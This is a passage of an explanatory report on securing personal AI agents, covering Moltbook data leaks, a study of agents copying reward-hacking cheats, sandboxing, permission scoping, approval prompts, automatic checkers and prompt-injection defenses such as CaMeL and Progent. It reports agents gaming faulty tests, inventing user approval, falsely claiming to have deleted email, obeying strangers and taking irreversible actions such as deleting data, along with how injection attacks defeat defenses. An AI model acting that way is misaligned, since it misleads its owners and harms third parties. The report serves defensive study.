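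Agents also gave away secrets on Moltbook without being attacked. Brach and colleagues collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days and ran them through a privacy filter. It found access keys, passwords and seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a cryptocurrency wallet. The filter masked something in 0.47% of the text fields, but that figure includes names and contact details. Because the filter matches patterns, some of the apparent credentials may have been examples or jokes.

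Moltbook had left its database unsecured, which exposed even owners whose agents had never posted a password. Li cites the security company Wiz, which discovered the problem, and 404 Media, which found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. The site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login token. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time.

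### Who wrote the posts?

The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that a person used the database flaw to publish at least one famous Moltbook post under an agent's name.

Li tried to estimate how common human involvement was from the timing of posts. Agents on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas people prompt them at odd times. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation,

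*CV* = *s* / *m*

where *m* is the average gap between posts and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account that posted exactly every four hours would score 0. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Li released two versions of the study five days apart, with quite different results:

| | February 7 version | February 12 version |
|---|---|---|
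| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Minimum posts per account | 3 | 5 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The second version covers a longer period, during which more accounts posted irregularly. The estimate depends on the method, and irregular timing has other possible causes. For example, an agent that wakes on schedule but posts only when it finds something interesting would also leave uneven gaps. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing also posted more promotional material, which supported the method, but this association disappeared in the second.

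After the shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. So irregular accounts probably did have more attentive owners. But many of those owners may only have told an agent to post or suggested a topic, rather than writing the posts themselves.

The evidence is stronger against the most sensational stories, in which agents appeared to become conscious or declare war on humanity. Li traced six viral phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments until the site intervened. Manik and Wang, by contrast, assumed that agents had written everything, so people may have written some of the warnings they counted.

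On March 10, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook and would bring its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reported that existing customers could keep using the site "temporarily." The site still had a running counter of agents in June, but its long-term future is unclear. Meta's Vishal Shah praised Moltbook for creating a registry that ties verified agents to human owners. Such a registry could have helped Shambaugh find out who was behind MJ Rathbun if GitHub had required agents to use it.

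### What agents pick up from one another

Agents can pass on useful knowledge. In case 9 of *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and a researcher prompted it to teach another agent, Mira. The first attempt failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website required a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. Mira reported the problem, and Doug suggested another address for the same papers, which worked. Doug also explained its browser setup so that Mira could handle similar tasks later.

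This was harmless, but agents can share a way around a safeguard just as easily. Ash was equally willing to give Jarvis the constitution that a stranger was using to control Ash.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also copy cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

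Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some other models reacted similarly. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Anthropic's models in general. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

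Catching the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had passed, compared with 82% when the record showed it had been accepted.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

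These results probably apply only partly to agents with social accounts. All the tasks were programming problems that agents could not pass honestly, so a teammate's cheat gave an agent a working solution as well as apparent permission to cheat. A Moltbook post rarely offers a way to pass a test. Upvotes might work like the "accepted" label, but Vaid didn't test this. Interaction on Moltbook was also limited. Brach and colleagues found that most comments replied directly to a post and that agents rarely formed lasting ties, whereas Vaid's agents worked on the same problem as their teammates.

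The cheating habit also faded when the conversation ended. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. An OpenClaw agent also relies on notes when it starts a new session, so it might lose a bad habit between sessions unless it had written the habit down.

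The results are more relevant to agents that work together in a shared channel, as Doug and Mira did. Mira had already moved a file for Shapira but still accepted Doug's warning about her. That fits Vaid's finding that warnings can work when nothing has marked the earlier behavior as acceptable. If Andy, their owner, had praised Mira for helping a colleague, Doug's warning might have had less effect.

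## How can an agent's reach be limited?

Limits on what an agent can reach still work after the agent has chosen a harmful action. For example, an agent can't delete a file on a computer it has no connection to, even if a stranger has convinced it to. Better training, a calmer persona file and warnings from other agents can make a harmful choice less likely, but they do nothing once the agent has made one. Most limits on reach, and most of the evidence for them, come from ordinary computer security. Each limit also takes away something an owner may want.

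### Isolation

An agent's sandbox can be a spare computer, a virtual machine or a container. Containers separate programs on one machine but usually let them share the operating system's core, or kernel. They use fewer resources than virtual machines, but a flaw in the shared kernel can let a program escape.

Isolation has to cover both files and the network. In a survey of how developers manage agents' risks, the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's reasoning about its own coding agent. Anthropic reasons that limits on files stop the agent from changing sensitive parts of the system, and limits on the network stop it from sending data out. If only one is in place, a hijacked agent can use the open route to get around the other. OpenAI's Codex has network access off by default and can edit only the files in its workspace.

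Personal credentials should also be kept out of the agent's environment. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) endorses security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict outgoing connections, monitor the agents, and keep home folders and cloud credentials away from them. The malicious ClawHub skills, which searched for saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, would have found little in such an environment. Keeping the hosting provider's token out of the project's files would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Network limits might not have stopped it, since the agent may have needed the same provider for its legitimate work.

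In *Agents of Chaos*, each agent had its own virtual machine, and none of the published cases damaged a researcher's personal computer. But the isolation did not prevent other harms, including the disclosure of private mail and the defamatory alarm that Ash sent to its contacts. Tighter network limits would not have solved this, because an agent that handles mail has to reach a mail server, and a hijacked agent can send stolen data by mail.

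The main drawback of sandboxing an agent is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. That may be why OpenClaw 2.0 comes with its sandbox switched off.

### Separate accounts

An owner can give an agent its own mailbox and social-media accounts instead of the password to a personal one. The agent then sees only mail the owner forwards or people send to it directly, and recipients can tell they are dealing with an assistant. If something goes wrong, the owner can close the agent's account without losing a personal one. If Summer Yue's agent had only had its own account, it could not have deleted mail from her main inbox, but it could not have tidied that inbox either.

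Operators can limit an agent's reach by giving it narrow, short-lived credentials. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They say each agent should have its own identity and keys, with temporary credentials that expire when the job is complete. A thief can do much less with a token that can read one calendar for an hour than with a password. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud also ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so a stolen copy does not work elsewhere. With Amazon's AgentCore, by contrast, researchers could use stolen credentials outside the platform.

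Bengio and colleagues also describe a proposal from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Under the proposal, an agent would prove both who it is and whom it is acting for, instead of posing as its user. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can check that they came from the agent.

Giving an agent its own account does not by itself make anyone answerable for what the agent does. For example, Scott Shambaugh could not tell from the accounts of the agent MJ Rathbun who was running it.

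An owner can also divide the work among several agents. NCC Group's *Securing agentic AI* recommends a central agent that hands tasks to sub-agents with known privileges and restricts the messages between them. OpenClaw can start sub-agents but does not offer this as a security feature. A sub-agent that has read something malicious can also pass it back to the central agent.

### Permissions for each task

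Companies usually assign permissions by role, so an accountant has access to everything an accountant might need. Assigning permissions task by task would be safer, but doing this for human employees takes too much time. An agent's task often arrives as written text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tests a system of this kind. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The employee's department limits must allow the permission, a classifier must predict from the task description that the task needs it, and it must not be part of a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. Some departments have exemptions from the combination rules.

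The experiment used 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

To measure the effect, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. There were four permissions in the highest tier, eight in the middle and three in the lowest, so an agent with all of them scored

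4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

The table shows how much of this total each version removed, on average, and how often it withheld something the task needed.

| Version | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus combination rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction. After both checks, an average of 4.85 points per task remained, of which only about 0.53 were for permissions the task didn't need. Even a perfect system could therefore have removed no more than about 86% of the original points.

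The wrongly denied permissions are a bigger problem. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system in a real company. The system had to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and be right about at least 90% of the permissions it granted. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that Noyan tried as the classifier, denied a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%.

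The 84.4% is a reduction in what a hijacked agent could use. The study did not measure how many attacks the system prevents, because all 600 tasks were legitimate. The system sets permissions before a task starts, so an agent that read a malicious email halfway through could not gain new ones from it. But the attacker could still misuse the permissions the task needed. Noyan also warns that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description.

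The combination rules were meant as a backstop but were crude. Without the classifier, they reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the worst-affected department, all 28 blocked tasks needed to contact websites and none needed to read uploaded files. The rule against combining the two still applied because the department was allowed to do both. Noyan suggests blocking the second action only when an agent has performed the first, but has not tested this.

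The method would probably work less well for a personal assistant. An instruction like "Send the March invoice to the auditor" makes the necessary permissions fairly clear, but "look after my inbox while I'm away" does not. If the system denied the agent something it needed in a quarter of tasks, the agent would often have to ask its owner for more access, which owners tend to grant.

### Asking a person first

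The simplest safeguard against an irreversible mistake is to have the agent framework hold an action until a person approves it. The Singapore government's framework for agents, as summarized by Bengio and colleagues, calls for approval when an action is high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or when the user has asked to be consulted. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

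A request for confirmation also has to reach the right person. The agent Ash asked for confirmation before it wiped its email setup, but it asked the stranger who wanted the wipe. Anthropic's models have occasionally invented a user's approval. The framework can prevent both problems by sending the request to the owner and accepting an answer only through a channel that the agent can't write to.

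Owners may approve an agent's requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one routine request in each coding session with a dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Hyrax adds that they blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

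Paid testers may have been less careful because they had less to lose than people working on their own machines. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automatic checker. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with people no longer reading the prompts.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. In the same Anthropic data, users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject a plan simply because it is poor, so the figure doesn't measure how well people detect danger. But it does suggest that an owner should review a few plans and irreversible steps instead of every command. Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks meant to wear people down with requests or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

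### Automatic checkers

A program can inspect each action before it runs, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. AgentTrust (Yang, 2026) sits between an agent and its tools and either allows each proposed action, issues a warning, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. It rewrites disguised commands in plainer form before comparing them with 170 rules. It also tracks earlier actions, so it can detect a dangerous sequence whose steps look harmless individually, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it away. For some dangerous commands, it suggests a safer alternative.

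The rules gave the correct verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios and 96.7% of another 630. These figures are probably too favorable because Yang wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and added rules after seeing which of the 630 scenarios the system got wrong. The scenarios also tested single labeled actions rather than live agents under attack.

Yang also tried adding a language model to check any action the rules had not blocked. It caught most of the dangerous actions that the rules had missed, but it raised more false alarms and took more than a second per action, compared with about two thousandths of a second for the rules. Unlike the rules, a language model can also be misled by a persuasive argument.

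Anthropic's auto mode, which also relies on a model, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%) from the experiment with paid testers. It did worse in other tests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites earlier Anthropic figures showing that the checker missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions in an independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

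| Checker | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Planted commands | 86.4% | Not given |
| Auto mode | Planted commands | 11% | Not given |
| Auto mode, earlier version | Real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | Ambiguous scenarios | 81% | Not given |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 300 scenarios | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| AgentTrust, rules and model | 300 scenarios | 0.8% | 9.0% |

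The checkers were tested too differently to be ranked. A clearly dangerous planted command is much easier to judge than an action the user might or might not have wanted. False alarms also add up. An agent that takes 200 safe actions a day would trigger about five with AgentTrust's rules and 18 with the added model, which brings back the problem of too many prompts.

A checker can also make things worse. In August 2026, Willison reported that auto mode had let a harmful process start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments when it introduced the feature (*Auto mode for Claude Code*).

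Checkers of this kind would have helped little with some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*. When Ash listed its owner's emails for a stranger, it ran the same command it would have run for its owner, so a checker would need information about who made the request to tell the two cases apart.

### Identity and recovery

The framework can identify who made a request by the sender's fixed account ID. OpenClaw also uses pairing codes for new senders. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model* notes that the codes expire after an hour and that each channel can have only three pending requests. It also warns that OpenClaw stores pairing credentials and access tokens in unencrypted files, so someone who can read the disk may be able to impersonate an approved sender. Pairing controls who may talk to the agent but doesn't limit what each person may ask for.

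Other measures help an owner recover after a failure. Logs can show what the agent did, but only if the agent can't alter them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents in environments without write access to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. It also recommends comparing agents' reports with independent records, which could have exposed Ash's false claim to have deleted an email. Detailed logs are also a target for attackers, because they may contain passwords and private messages.

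Backups protect against both attacks and accidents, provided the agent can't use its credentials to delete them, as it could at PocketOS. An agent's memory needs backups too, so that an owner who discovers a planted instruction can restore an earlier version. Restoring it would also erase whatever the agent had legitimately learned since.

Limits on spending, storage and running time are easy to set and don't require judging whether an action is malicious. A time limit would have ended the background scripts that Ash left running, and a limit on incoming mail might have kept Doug and Mira's server working. These limits will sometimes interrupt a long job that the owner wanted.

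An owner also needs to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. In a case study of OpenClaw cited by Bengio and colleagues, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running the stop function on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. A stop function that worked from her phone would have helped Yue. IBM researchers propose a gradual response that first slows an agent's tool calls, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases.

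A stop function is of little use when the damage takes nine seconds, as it did at PocketOS. In such cases the service the agent is acting on can help more, for example by keeping deleted data for a few days before erasing it. This kind of recovery isn't possible for an email that a stranger has already read.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* program. It confirmed 24 flaws, of which two were high-severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. According to ClawBeat, which summarizes OpenClaw's own account from September 2026, researchers used AI to search for flaws and human experts then reviewed the results. The fixes are in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

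Besides losing permissions between the steps of a request, the software sometimes failed to update them. An owner might let an agent read a mailbox, then withdraw the permission after the agent has started a long task. If the software checks permissions only when the task begins, the agent can keep reading mail for hours. Checking again before each action prevents this. The Australian Signals Directorate had warned in May about such outdated "allow" decisions.

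Another group of flaws arose because OpenClaw used several internal names for the same thing, so a restriction on one name may not apply when a request uses another. Such mistakes are familiar from other software, and *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same is true of many vulnerabilities in agent systems. Programmers know how to repair these flaws, unlike a model's susceptibility to persuasion, which nobody knows how to eliminate.

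The audit had no critical findings, which is reassuring, but this does not mean that OpenClaw never had critical flaws. OpenClaw says it published 14 of the 109 GitHub reports labeled critical and closed the other 95 as invalid. Some of the invalid reports described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended feature. The audit covered the software, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent will obey the wrong person.

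### What governments and researchers advise

The most cautious advice comes from the May 2026 guidance by the cybersecurity centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain and two American agencies, CISA and the NSA. They advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For now, they also advise putting containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency.

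In the same document, the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These recommendations are somewhat at odds with the rule that limits agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies probably mean the rule as a starting point, to be relaxed as the technology matures, but they don't say what evidence would justify that.

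They also make some weaker recommendations, such as having agents check one another's work and requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action. Agents that share a model or a source of information, as Doug and Mira did when they checked their owner's identity, can easily make the same mistake.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed standards. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in 2026, and a paper from NIST's cybersecurity center on how to identify agents and authorize their actions. NIST also plans security controls for AI systems that will cover agents working together. These standards could eventually help developers more than general advice does, because two products can check each other's credentials only if they use the same format. They will be less useful to an owner setting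 up an agent today.

The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States. Its companion report sets out ten principles. They cover least privilege, identifying agents, recording their actions, testing them before release, monitoring them afterwards, stopping them when necessary and having people review important decisions. For each principle, the report divides the work among developers, the organizations that use agents, and cloud companies. It is less restrictive than the six agencies because it lets agents earn autonomy through reliable performance. Bengio and colleagues call the findings exploratory and say methods for groups of agents are especially immature.

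All three efforts emphasize limited permissions and clear identities. So do the Chinese recommendations cited in the companion report, one of which tells users not to give agents administrator rights. This agreement is only modest evidence that the advice works, because the groups read one another's publications, and the companion report builds partly on the six agencies' guidance. None of them reports a test in which following the advice reduced successful attacks.

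### Low-risk tasks and usefulness

People install OpenClaw largely because it can reach their mail, files and accounts. Personal mail is sensitive, so an owner who strictly followed the six agencies' advice to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks could not use the agent for one of its main purposes. The agencies wrote mostly for governments and companies, including critical infrastructure operators, for whom such caution is easier to justify. But in August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to keep to such tasks too.

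The benefits of broader access are real but hard to measure. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the most active programmers may also be the most likely to use it. Hardening also has a measurable downside, since agents on the hardened framework SeClaw completed fewer ordinary tasks than those on OpenClaw. Britain's cybersecurity center, in a text reprinted by New Business, expects significant benefits from agents in many settings and advises people to start small and plan for failure.

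It can also be difficult to tell in advance which tasks are low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate issued its August advice after an agent trying to get its user a place removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The task sounds harmless, but the customer who lost out had no say in it.

Whether a task is "low-risk" is a less useful test than whether the owner can undo the worst thing the agent could do and whether that would hurt anyone else. Deleting files from a folder with a protected backup passes this test, but sending mail to strangers fails it, even when the task is trivial.

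An owner can often keep much of an agent's benefit while letting it prepare actions but not carry them out. For example, an agent that reads mail and drafts replies saves most of the work even if it cannot send them. It needs neither permission to delete anything nor access to other websites. However, the owner has to read each draft before sending it, and may stop doing so after a few hundred good ones.

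## Can a system keep untrusted text from triggering actions?

Some designs fix the steps an agent can take before any model reads a stranger's email, which can guarantee that nothing in the email will add a step. The email can still mislead the agent about facts, and these designs make agents less useful. In one test, a model completed fewer than half as many tasks with such a design as without one.

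The main argument for a guarantee is that other defenses have done badly against determined attackers. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study of 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which had reportedly kept attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to each defense, more than 90% of their attacks succeeded against most of the 12. Participants in a 500-person online competition beat all 12.

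### Two rules of thumb

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) introduced the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If any one of the three is missing, an attacker can't use an injected instruction to steal the data. Loading an image from a website or showing the user a link can send data out, even if the agent has no messaging tool.

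Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

An agent with a shell and a social-media account normally has everything on both lists:

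| Property | Trifecta | Rule of Two | How this agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Yes | Yes | Replies, direct messages, downloaded web pages |
| Private data | Yes | Yes, along with sensitive systems | Files and stored credentials that the shell can open |
| Sending data out | Yes | Yes | Posts, messages, any command that contacts a website |
| Changing things | No | Yes, as part of the same property as sending | Shell commands, account settings |

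Shell access alone can let an agent read untrusted text, reach private data, and take actions. To comply with the Rule of Two, which allows only two of these without human supervision, the owner could have the agent ignore everything strangers write, move it to an empty machine with no private data, or approve each post and command. Each option removes much of the reason for having the agent.

The second option is also risky. Meta's original diagram marked an agent as safe if it read untrusted text and could change things but had no private data. Willison objected that such an agent can still do harm. Meta's team accepted the objection and now presents the rule as a minimum. The agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on a stranger even though its operator had kept personal data out of its reach, but nobody has shown that an injection caused the attack.

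Parkinson and colleagues propose software that would enforce the rule by charging an agent for extra permissions out of a limited budget. The price is multiplied by

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the share of the three properties that the session has already acquired. With one property the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the software refuses any request that would add the third. Nobody has tested the scheme, and it assumes that nothing in the agent's context or memory outlives the session. OpenClaw agents keep notes. An agent could read a hostile email on Monday, when it has no shell, and load its note about that email on Tuesday, when it has one.

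### A planner and a reader

A more ambitious approach lets the agent keep all three properties but controls how they interact. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. The planner receives the owner's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a reader that has no tools. The framework stores the reader's answer under a name such as "summary 1," and the planner can tell the framework to display summary 1 without receiving its contents.

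Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design in 2025. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to read the notes, extract the address and send the document. But an attacker can plant an instruction in the notes that makes the reader return a different address. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though every step follows the plan.

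### CaMeL

The researchers' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels to the data. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line and calls the tools and the reader as needed. It labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call.

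Values inherit labels from whatever they came from. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A sentence based on a public web page and a private email counts as coming from both, so only people allowed to read the email may receive it.

The separation of planner and reader provides the main guarantee, called control-flow integrity. Let *u* be the owner's request, *d* the untrusted text and *M* the model. An ordinary agent chooses each action from both:

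action = *M*(*u*, *d*)

In CaMeL, the planner chooses the whole program from the request alone:

program = *M*(*u*)

Untrusted text enters only when the interpreter runs the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the owner asks the agent to cancel a viewing once the landlord agrees to a lease, a forged email can trigger the cancellation. But an email can't add steps to the program.

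The current software may not fully enforce the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite research that found the interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, a program might set a value to "yes" if an email contains a certain word and to "no" otherwise. The interpreter may treat that value as trusted because both words came from the planner, even though the email's content determined which one was used.

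### One email, two agents

Suppose an owner asks an agent to search this week's email for the date of the next choir concert and post it on a public account. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to post a letter from the owner's doctor.

In an ordinary agent, the framework adds the week's mail, including the stranger's email, to the context. If the model follows the instruction, it requests a search for the doctor's letter and then a post containing its text. The owner has given the agent both tools, so the framework carries out both requests. The agent may post the concert date too, and the owner may not notice anything wrong until somebody replies.

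In CaMeL, the planner receives only the owner's request and writes a program that fetches this week's mail, has the reader find the date, and posts the answer. The stranger's instruction reaches only the reader, which can't search for anything, and no step in the program looks for the letter. If the letter is more than a week old, the program never fetches it and the attack fails.

If the letter also arrived this week, the reader already has its text, and the stranger's instruction could make the reader return the letter instead of the date. If the planner specified that the answer must be a date, the interpreter rejects the letter. Otherwise the letter reaches the posting step, where the interpreter checks its label. Only the owner may read the mail that the text came from, but anyone can read the account, so the policy blocks the post or requires the owner's approval.

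The real concert date came from the same mail, so it would have the same label, and the policy would also block a post with the correct date. The owner could approve each post or write an exception for dates, but the exception would let the stranger get the agent to announce the wrong evening.

### Results on AgentDojo

Much of this research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. The attacks are instructions hidden in data the agent reads.

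*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses. CaMeL was the most effective, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. With no attack present, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of the banking, Slack and travel tasks without a defense and 28.1% with CaMeL. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because its planner has to write a program.

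CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by a smaller but still substantial 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

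They also rebuilt AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL, an extended version that also protects messages between agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
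| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so the improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planner. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its resistance. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and a model that resists them may still fail against an attacker who adapts. For the newest models, the best argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and that a benchmark therefore can't test.

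AgentDojo also favors designs that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan midway. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all require such changes and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. An owner who relied on AgentDojo alone would probably underestimate how often CaMeL keeps an agent from completing legitimate tasks.

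### Progent and rules for tool calls

A system can also let the model read everything and check only the actions it attempts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares every tool call with a list of rules about the tool's name and settings, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first rules from the owner's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

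An attacker might trick that model into loosening the rules, so Progent checks each change mathematically. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, Progent automatically accepts new rules *P*′ only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

meaning that they allow nothing new. Any other change needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes did.

In the concert example, the first rules would allow a search of this week's mail and one post. A search for an older letter would match no rule, so Progent would block it. But Progent doesn't track where text came from. If the letter had instead been among this week's mail, the agent could put it in the one permitted post unless a rule limited the post's contents to something like a date.

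With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, even in a deliberately careless setting where the system approved every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defense and succeeded in 7.7% of cases with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. They also found that Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, much less than CaMeL did. On the longer tasks in AgentDyn, however, Progent's usefulness also dropped sharply, because good rules are harder to write when the agent has more tools.

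Progent's guarantee is narrower than CaMeL's. The agent can't gain permissions without approval, but injected text can still affect how it uses the permissions it already has. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent writes, and that its protection depends on correct rules.

### Successors from 2026

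ROPE, a newer system, accepts a sensitive setting, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace the value to the user. Attacks on it succeeded at most 11% of the time in every category of AgentDojo task that Ma and colleagues examined, and it reduced usefulness by at most 7 points. These results are promising, but Ma also led the work on ROPE, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

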